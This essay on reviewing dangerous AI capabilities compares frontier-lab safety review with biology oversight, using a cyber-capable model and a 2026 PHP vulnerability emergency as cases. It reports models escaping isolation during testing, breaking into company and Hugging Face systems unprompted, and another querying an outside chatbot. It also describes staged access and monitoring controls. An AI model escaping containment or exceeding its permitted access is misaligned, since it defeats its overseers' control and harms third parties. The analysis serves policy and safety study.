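OpenAI has a threshold for cyberattacks, and its model Astra reached the highest level, Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated August 18, 2026, reported preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. The company had halted some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Two weeks after that announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating with further tests. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit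 them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has since released Astra with stronger safeguards. Its framework calls for more protection rather than a ban, even at the most dangerous rating.

In November, OpenAI described how it controls a model before and after release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. An article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the system in detail. A model is used first in isolated research, then by employees, and finally by the public. It must pass a safety review before each wider use, and if the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

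OpenAI changes its safeguards as the model's use changes. During research, it relies mostly on keeping the model off the internet and monitoring it, because it does not yet trust training alone to make the model behave. Employees then use the model for real work, with access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI considers this a large increase in risk, so before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Before a public release, it runs more tests, including outside tests for its most capable models, and re-examines any warnings from internal use.

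A biology project usually has one main federal review, before it receives funding. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, can use what they learned at one stage to decide about the next. This is sensible because nobody can estimate the danger well beforehand.

### Outside testers

Governments play a much smaller role in these decisions than in those about biology research. The United Kingdom and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024, and both have since renamed them. Under voluntary agreements, the two institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024 and gave the companies their findings. They could warn a company about a model but could not stop its release. OpenAI now asks governments to strengthen the public institutions that run such tests.

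Private organizations do some of the same work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, introduces a pilot in which four research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine OpenAI's models and safeguards on its premises. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. Anthropic has committed to seeking at least one public outside review of a risk report if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the published version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. In other cases the trust can request a review. The trust must also approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether it reached the right conclusions.

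Measured against GAO's five elements of oversight, the developers do well on technical expertise and poorly on independence and enforcement. They publish more about their reasoning than HHS ever did about its reviews, but they choose what to publish. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group decides when employees disagree over whether to disclose an incident, and it also advises on releases. Anthropic has one useful internal check. It shares each complete risk report with at least 200 employees and promises not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

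The table compares both companies' rules with the 2026 policy for biology.

| Part of the review | Biology, 2026 policy | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Research that could lead to any of seven outcomes with significant consequences | Four capability thresholds, plus a report every three to six months | High or Critical capability, plus each move to wider use |
| Who identifies it | Researcher, with the university's certification | Company's experts | Company's staff |
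| Who decides | Funding agency, on a federal panel's advice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Decision rule | Project must fall outside the banned class | Company explains whether benefits justify risks | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize severe risk |
| Conditions | Risk mitigation plan | Filters, vetted access, protection against theft | Isolation, filters, monitoring, vetted access |
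| Audit | Random checks of up to 25% of negative attestations | Yearly check of procedures; outside review of some reports | Pilot with four outside groups; board committee |

### Why a capability is not an experiment

Some of these differences exist only because companies wrote one set of rules and a government wrote the other. Others would remain even if the same people wrote both, because a capability is a different kind of thing from an experiment.

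An experiment answers a particular question, so a reviewer can consider whether the answer is worth having and whether a safer method would provide it. Because an AI capability has no single purpose and its developer can't list all its uses in advance, its total benefit is very hard to estimate. For the same reason, it makes little sense to ask for a safer method for the capability as a whole.

The generality of AI capabilities also helps reviewers. A developer can permit one use and block another, or trust some customers more than others, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. Reviewers of a capability can therefore set different permissions for different uses and customers, whereas reviewers of an experiment mainly have to decide whether and how the laboratory will do it.

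The evidence also differs. Scientists had to predict how dangerous altered flu viruses would be, and two of their estimates differed by a factor of 40 million. A developer can test whether a finished model can do the task, then repeat the test with better tools or after further training. OpenAI could resolve its doubt about Astra within weeks because the model already existed.

A test can easily underestimate a model, however. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its own tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, although it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Tests can also miss rare successes. Suppose a model manages a certain break-in once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who runs it 100 times has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no success (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90), but an attacker who runs it 5,000 times has a better than 99 percent chance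 of at least one (1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993). A low success rate is therefore not very reassuring when an attacker can fail without consequence and retry at little expense.

Measuring a model's capability is also not enough to determine the expected harm. Reviewers still have to estimate how many people would misuse the model, whether they could carry out the remaining steps, and how well the defenses would hold. In the laboratory study, access to a capable model did not significantly improve novices' performance. AI developers have better evidence about capability than biologists do, but they are about as uncertain about the other factors.

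Testing can cause an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI reduced the safeguards on some models to test the full extent of their skill at cyberattacks. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to attack it. On September 20 another model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

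A review just before release would have come too late for either incident. For dangerous models, training and testing are the equivalent of the laboratory work, and they need their own review beforehand. OpenAI seems to agree. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. According to the paper, the company is still working toward full safety cases.

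Developers can also change access to a model after its release, which virologists can't do with a published method. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filters two months after release and could tighten them again. Doing so wouldn't undo harm already done with the model, but it can prevent further cases. This makes it more reasonable to release a model on incomplete evidence, as long as the developer monitors for misuse and is willing to act on what it finds.

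This advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone can then copy the model and run it without filters, and nobody can recall the copies. Removing dangerous material from the training data gives only limited protection. Chan and colleagues describe a biological model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, a safeguard that other researchers partly undid with additional training. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model is therefore as irreversible as publishing a dangerous paper. Someone who steals the weights can also run the model without filters, so both companies treat security as part of the review.

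The last difference is who gains from the decision. Biology's reviewers have conflicts of interest too, but a funding agency doesn't profit when a project goes ahead. An AI developer earns money from a release and may lose customers to a competitor if it waits. Its executives also set the capability threshold, employ the people who test whether a model has reached it, and decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

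These reviews do not appear to be a sham. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, and after the September incident it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted customers when it could have sold it to everyone. These decisions presumably cost a lot of money. But both of OpenAI's pauses followed an escape from isolation, so they are better evidence that the company responds to accidents than that it would refuse a profitable release because of a forecast. Nobody outside these companies can check how often executives overruled a cautious employee, just as nobody outside NIH could count the proposals it should have referred.

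## Designing a review for AI capabilities

An outside review could provide that check, but this kind of review did poorly in biology. Anyone deciding whether to borrow from the biology model or reject it first needs to know why.

### Why biology's record is poor

One explanation is bad procedure. The 2017 framework had no standard for its main trigger, and NIH's reviewers of the EcoHealth Alliance grant had no rule for choosing a baseline virus. A few pages of better instructions could fix such faults, and agencies sometimes accept these repairs. In 2017, for example, GAO recommended that CDC strengthen its oversight of select agents, and CDC did so, though this doesn't show that laboratories became safer.

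A less hopeful explanation is that nobody can answer the question in advance. Fouchier's and his critics' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of 40 million, and GAO's experts could not agree on the benefits even with hindsight. A form or deadline would not have helped them find out how often an infected laboratory worker starts a pandemic. Making the two sides reconcile their figures line by line would have caught some mistakes and narrowed the gap, but probably not enough for them to agree on a verdict.

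The third explanation is political control. The White House set aside the 2024 policy a day before it was due to take effect, and NIH's principal deputy director had the agency pause projects that its own reviewers considered safe. But most of this evidence dates from 2025 or later and concerns whole classes of research, so it doesn't explain why NIH made so few referrals before then. An elected government is also entitled to decide how much risk the public should bear, and the harm comes when officials change a verdict without new evidence or published reasons.

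Each explanation fits a different part of the record.

| What went wrong | Likeliest cause | What it implies for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Few referrals, and no way to count missed ones | Procedure | Log every model that staff flag, and recheck a sample of the rest |
| Estimates of harm millions of times apart | A question nobody can answer in advance | Allow access in stages and measure what happens |
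| Years of suspensions and rewriting | Politics, made worse by procedure | Set deadlines, and require written reasons for overruling reviewers |

Reviewers of an AI system can test the finished model, but they still have to guess who will misuse it. A chief executive can also overrule a cautious panel as easily as a government official can.

A review could keep records that show what caused a problem. Suppose two panels judge the same model separately. If they disagree about what the rule means, the procedure is at fault. If they agree on the rule and the test results but give very different probabilities of harm, the problem is the limit of what anyone can know. If they agree and somebody overrules them, the problem is who controls the decision.

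### The PHP emergency

Automated discovery of software flaws is a good test case for such a review, because defenders and attackers want it for the same purpose and some of the results are already public. In October 2026, it caused a worldwide emergency over PHP, a free programming language used by about 70 percent of websites.

According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer found the first signs in 2024 that PHP could corrupt its own memory when a request used up its allowance at the wrong moment. Nobody found a practical way to exploit the flaw, and every repair had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team decided by consensus and could not agree on a repair. The foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

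*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif began an OpenAI-funded audit of PHP on July 30, 2026. Twelve days later, Calif had used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was already generally available, to develop a working attack that needed no password. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. On August 24, Google's security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it.

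The repair was hard, requiring changes to about 200 files and more than 10,000 lines of new code, according to Pearlman (2026) in *PHP2Shell*. Meanwhile, a coalition of maintainers, researchers and security companies prepared protections in secret, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The secrecy ended on October 20, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' official identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. Cybersecurity agencies in the European Union and Britain advised organizations to take systems offline. Companies and governments took down hundreds of websites, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. The PHP project released the repairs on October 21, 71 days after Calif's report.

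Some attackers tried to exploit the flaw before the patches came out, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. But the mass break-ins that many people feared did not happen in the first days. Arghire describes "mass activity" soon after the patches came out, whereas the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests the opposite. Both can be right if attackers tried many servers and got into few. Fadilpašić (2026), in *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, likewise describes a sharp rise in attempts and "limited success".

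### Defining the capability and the choices

Suppose that in December 2026 a developer wants to know whether to release a new model that is clearly better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. A panel would need a specific definition of the capability to judge, because "good at hacking" is too vague. A usable definition might be that a skilled researcher, given the model, a program's source code and two weeks, can find an unknown flaw and build an attack that takes control of a test server.

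The definition of the capability should include the researcher using the model. Calif thought that its own knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model, and said that no model can yet find every flaw from simple prompts. A test with novices would have measured a different and much weaker capability. The panel should also measure how well the model fixes flaws, because a model that finds them much faster than anyone can fix them could leave defenders worse off.

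The developer has at least three choices.

| Who gets the model | What defenders can do | What attackers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the company | Search with the models already on sale | The same, until a rival releases an equal model |
| Vetted defenders for 90 days, then everyone | Find and repair flaws before most attackers can look | Use weaker models, steal this one or wait |
| Everyone at once | Search immediately, but wait weeks for repairs | Search immediately, and need only one flaw |

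Websites would still be at risk if the model were kept private. The PHP flaws had been there for more than a decade, Calif found a way to exploit one with a model anyone could use, and attackers were trying to exploit the flaws before the fix came out. The panel therefore has to compare releasing the model with withholding it while others keep searching for flaws.

The PHP case contains evidence for both sides. It favors defenders in that friendly researchers reported the danger more than two months before the first documented attack attempts. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, says secrecy probably prevented many break-ins by giving the largest hosting companies time to protect their servers. He also thinks defenders were lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. A better model would make such flaws easier to exploit, so the next case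 may not end as well.

Attackers benefit most from slow repairs. Many servers run old versions of PHP, and their owners may not update them for months or years. Three teams reported the same underlying fault within 25 days of the start of Calif's audit, so a hostile team with the same tools could presumably have found it too. The first repair was also incomplete. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on November 19 that PHP had fixed seven more critical problems, including one left over from October.

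Repairs are limited by how much work the people doing them can handle. PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and contractors. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict. Between July and October, the team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every published flaw. A model that produces more reports would slow this team down unless it also helped sort them.

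### A threshold for the decision

Two panels now read the same file without conferring. Each member writes down an estimate before any discussion, so that nobody simply follows a senior colleague, as may have happened with the EcoHealth grant. The question is how likely it is that a given form of release would raise expected harm over the next year, compared with no release. Suppose Panel A answers 40 percent for releasing the model to everyone at once and 5 percent for starting with vetted defenders. Panel B answers 60 percent and 15 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

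To turn a probability into a decision, the panels need to know how bad each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that release raises risk, C_f the cost of restricting a model that would have lowered it, and C_m the cost of releasing a model that raises it. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, and releasing has one of p × C_m. Restriction is the cheaper choice if

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

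which rearranges to

p > C_f ÷ (C_f + C_m)

This is the net-effect calculation in a more convenient form. If a wrong release is 50 times as bad as a wrong restriction, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent, so reviewers should restrict a capability even if they are 97 percent sure it is safe. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent.

| C_m ÷ C_f | Restrict above | Everyone at once (A 40%, B 60%) | Vetted defenders first (A 5%, B 15%) |
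|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Panels split | Both allow |
| 3 | 25% | Both restrict | Both allow |
| 10 | 9% | Both restrict | Panels split |
| 50 | 2% | Both restrict | Both restrict |

The panels' estimates are the same in every row, so only the cost ratio changes the verdict on vetted access from approval to refusal. A ratio of 50 or more seems reasonable for a model that could help someone design a pandemic virus. It seems too high for software flaws, because wrongly restricting the model also harms people by leaving flaws in place for attackers to find. A ratio of about 3 is a guess that accounts for this harm. It rules out releasing the model to everyone at once but allows the release that starts with defenders.

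Nobody knows C_m precisely, so the panels should use its probability-weighted average rather than its most likely value, because the formula compares expected harms. Suppose they think there is a 90 percent chance that a wrong release does twice as much harm as a wrong restriction, and a 10 percent chance that it does 200 times as much, perhaps because an attack could spread to hospitals and power stations. The most likely ratio, 2, gives a threshold of 33 percent, and both panels allow vetted access. The average ratio is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 200 = 21.8, which gives a threshold of 4.4 percent, and both panels refuse access.

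This gives a lot of influence to whoever imagines the worst disaster, so the panels should count an extreme cost only if somebody describes the steps that would lead to it and estimates how likely they are. The panels could also calculate how many times as costly as a wrong restriction a wrong release would have to be for the two choices to break even. At Panel B's 15 percent, the ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7. At Panel A's 5 percent, it is 19. People who can't say what C_m is may still be able to say whether it is more than 19 times C_f.

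If the panels' estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the developer should choose the narrower form of access and publish both estimates. Averaging them would hide the disagreement, which is one of the most useful results of having two panels.

### Conditions and a date to check them

A cost ratio of 3 means giving the model to vetted defenders first. The PHP case suggests how long their head start should be. Calif took 12 days to find a working attack, and the maintainers took another 71 to release a repair, 83 days in total. A 30-day head start would have ended while the maintainers were still writing the repair. A 90-day head start would have covered the first repair with a week to spare. It would not have covered the second repair, in November, or protected the owners who still haven't updated.

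OpenAI has published criteria for deciding whom to tell about a serious software flaw before the public learns of it. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), the company considers an organization's protective role, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The software's maintainers make the final decision. The plan does not set how long the secrecy should last, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers for advice. The same criteria would also work for deciding who gets early access to a model.

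The review should also require the developer to pay for both finding and repairing flaws, because PHP's maintainers had a warning in 2024 but lacked the people and the decision process to act on it. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidized access for defenders who are short of money. This will help them find flaws, but somebody still has to check and install the repairs. Whittaker notes that reports to the PHP Foundation are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same.

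The head start should end early if a rival makes an equally capable model generally available, since waiting would then hold back only honest users. The developer should postpone the wider release if attackers steal the model or defenders fall badly behind on repairs. OpenAI's plan has similar triggers for changing when it discloses a flaw.

Finally, the panels set a date, say six months after the wider release, and write down predictions that someone can then mark right or wrong. They could estimate the chance that attackers use a flaw found with such a model to break into more than 10,000 servers, or that maintainers repair half of all critical flaws within 60 days. A prediction that "misuse will increase" would be too vague to mark.

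A prediction's score is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If Panel A gives the mass break-in a 10 percent chance and Panel B gives it 40 percent, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.16 if it never happens. If it does happen, A scores 0.81 and B scores 0.36. One event is weak evidence of which panel predicts better, but average scores over several dozen events begin to be informative.

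### How well experts forecast misuse

The little evidence available suggests that experts are not yet very good at judging AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, among others, for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing indicated that an existing model already had.

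So the experts were off by years on the part of the question that a test could settle. Nobody can check their other estimate, a fivefold increase in risk, because such epidemics are too rare. A review should therefore use tests to judge what a model can do, reserve its experts for questions about attackers and defenses, and treat their numbers as rough.

The PHP case includes a few more forecasts. In 2024 PHP's developers suspected that the memory problem might be exploitable but gave priority to more concrete faults, and two years later it was an emergency. Whittaker admits that in October he was among those who expected a wave of mass hacking, which did not come. OpenAI predicted that findings like the PHP flaws would "increase sharply in the coming months". In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026), a specialist in how companies disclose flaws, also expected many more cases that require several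 organizations to coordinate. The seven critical repairs in November fit both predictions, but neither included a number, so it's hard to say how accurate they were.

Whittaker's forecast is also difficult to score because precautions may have changed the outcome. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the alarm had been an overreaction. It may have been, or taking hundreds of websites offline and protecting the big hosts in advance may have prevented the break-ins. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by making conditional predictions, such as how many attacks to expect on servers whose owners have not updated by a certain date. Those servers are closer to the untreated group that pandemic research lacks.

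### Keeping up with releases

Google released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, as the testing firm Artificial Analysis noted in November. That is about one every 12 days. If each needed a 90-day review, a panel would be reviewing about seven of Google's models at once, and Google would have released several successors to each model by the time the panel reached a verdict. There are better ways to use reviewers' time, though each has a weakness.

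| Approach | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Review the capability once | Costs little and gives developers a clear answer | The verdict goes out of date as models improve |
| Review only large changes | Concentrates effort on models that may alter the verdict | Someone must define "large", and small changes add up |
| Set a deadline with a default | Ends uncertainty even if reviewers are late | Rewards whichever side benefits from running out the clock |

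PHP's memory problem shows how a single assessment becomes outdated. The 2024 judgment was defensible when nobody could find an attack, but it became wrong when better tools arrived. A review that approved automated flaw-finding in 2024 would also be outdated by now.

Reviewing only large changes is more promising if reviewers compare each model with the last one they reviewed. Suppose each release is 10 percent better than the one before on a fixed set of tests, and a 30 percent improvement triggers a review. The third release after a review would qualify, because 1.1³ = 1.33, whereas no release would ever qualify if it were compared only with its immediate predecessor. Outside discoveries should also trigger a review. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on general sale when Calif showed what an expert could do with it, so a rule that covered only new models would have missed that discovery.

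The rules should state whether a model is held or released if reviewers miss the deadline, because someone gains from delay either way. If the model is held, reviewers can be late without consequences for themselves, as the 17-month suspension of NIH projects shows. If it is released, a developer can submit a confusing file and wait for the deadline to pass. The review period should therefore start only when someone other than the developer confirms that the file is complete.

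The default should also depend on the size of the change. After a small improvement, the model could be released at the deadline under the conditions already in force. After a large one, if the review is late, the model could go to vetted defenders while the public waits. That compromise suits models that can find software flaws, because withholding them from everyone also does harm. For a model that might help someone make a pandemic pathogen, the safer default is to withhold it, because defenders could not vaccinate the world with a 90-day head start.

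### Tests, secrecy and capture

Developers may shape the tests, because they know which ones their model will fail and can choose the tools, the time limit and the testers. Even honest tests can mislead. Earlier in 2026 the PHP Foundation helped scan PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, apparently without learning how dangerous a memory problem in it was. A different team then used a generally available model to build an attack. A panel should therefore have at least two outside teams choose and run their own tests, and treat a failure to find anything as weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

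Openness may also inform attackers. OpenAI warned that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and two identification numbers were enough to start the rush in October. The repair is also a clue, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) criticizes a software company for shipping the fixes before the agreed date. The company's chief executive cited reports that attackers were already using the flaws, but Barnes argues those reports are unconvincing.

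Every organization that gets early notice adds to the chance of a leak. If each of n organizations has a 1 percent chance of leaking, independently of the others, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99^n, or about 10 percent for 10 organizations, 39 percent for 50 and 63 percent for 100. A panel that reviews a capability rarely needs to know about particular unrepaired flaws, so it can publish its estimates and reasons at once and withhold the technical examples until the repairs are out. The need to keep flaws secret doesn't justify concealing who reviewed the case or how they weighed it.

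A panel may also come to serve the industry it judges. The people who know the PHP case best have ties to that industry, since OpenAI paid for Calif's audit and Google owns Wiz. Excluding everyone with such ties would leave a panel with little expertise, so these people should give evidence but not vote. Different bodies should appoint the two panels to make it harder to capture both. If one panel is consistently more lenient than the other and its forecasts score worse, outsiders will have a reason to look at who appointed it.

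The same capability may lower risk under one kind of access and raise it under another, as it did in the worked example. A verdict should therefore always name the form of access, and "this model is safe" should not count as one. The same release can also help some people and hurt others. Large hosting companies can repair their servers during the head start, while the owner of a neglected website gets no benefit and then faces attackers who can study the published repair. The panels should estimate the effect on each group separately, because an average improvement could hide a large loss for the people least able to protect themselves.

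### Which recommendations have evidence behind them

Some of these proposals rest on things that happened and others on argument alone.

| Recommendation | Basis | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Include the user's skill in the definition | Evidence: Calif's account, and the study in which AI did not significantly improve novices' laboratory work | Novices match experts when both have the model |
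| Give defenders about 90 days first | Evidence from one case | Typical repairs take much more or less time |
| Pay for repairs as well as searches | Evidence: PHP's stalled fix and its load of invalid reports | Models begin to repair flaws reliably without maintainers |
| Use two panels that judge separately | Mostly reasoning, with some support from studies of grant review | The second panel almost never changes a decision |
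| Decide by a cost-ratio threshold | Reasoning: the formula is sound, but the ratio is a judgment | Panels can't agree on the ratio even roughly |
| Review large changes, with a default | Reasoning, with support from biology's delays | Important risks come from changes too small to trigger a review |
| Score forecasts on a fixed date | Reasoning | Scores don't predict which panel will do better next time |

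The PHP evidence probably makes the case for a head start look stronger than it is. PHP is so important that OpenAI, Google's Wiz and the internet company Cloudflare all helped prepare for the disclosure, and the foundation's staff eventually worked on it around the clock. OpenAI says it has already found several other significant flaws in widely used software. Most programs will not get as much help as PHP did, and 90 days may not be enough for a small project with one unpaid maintainer.
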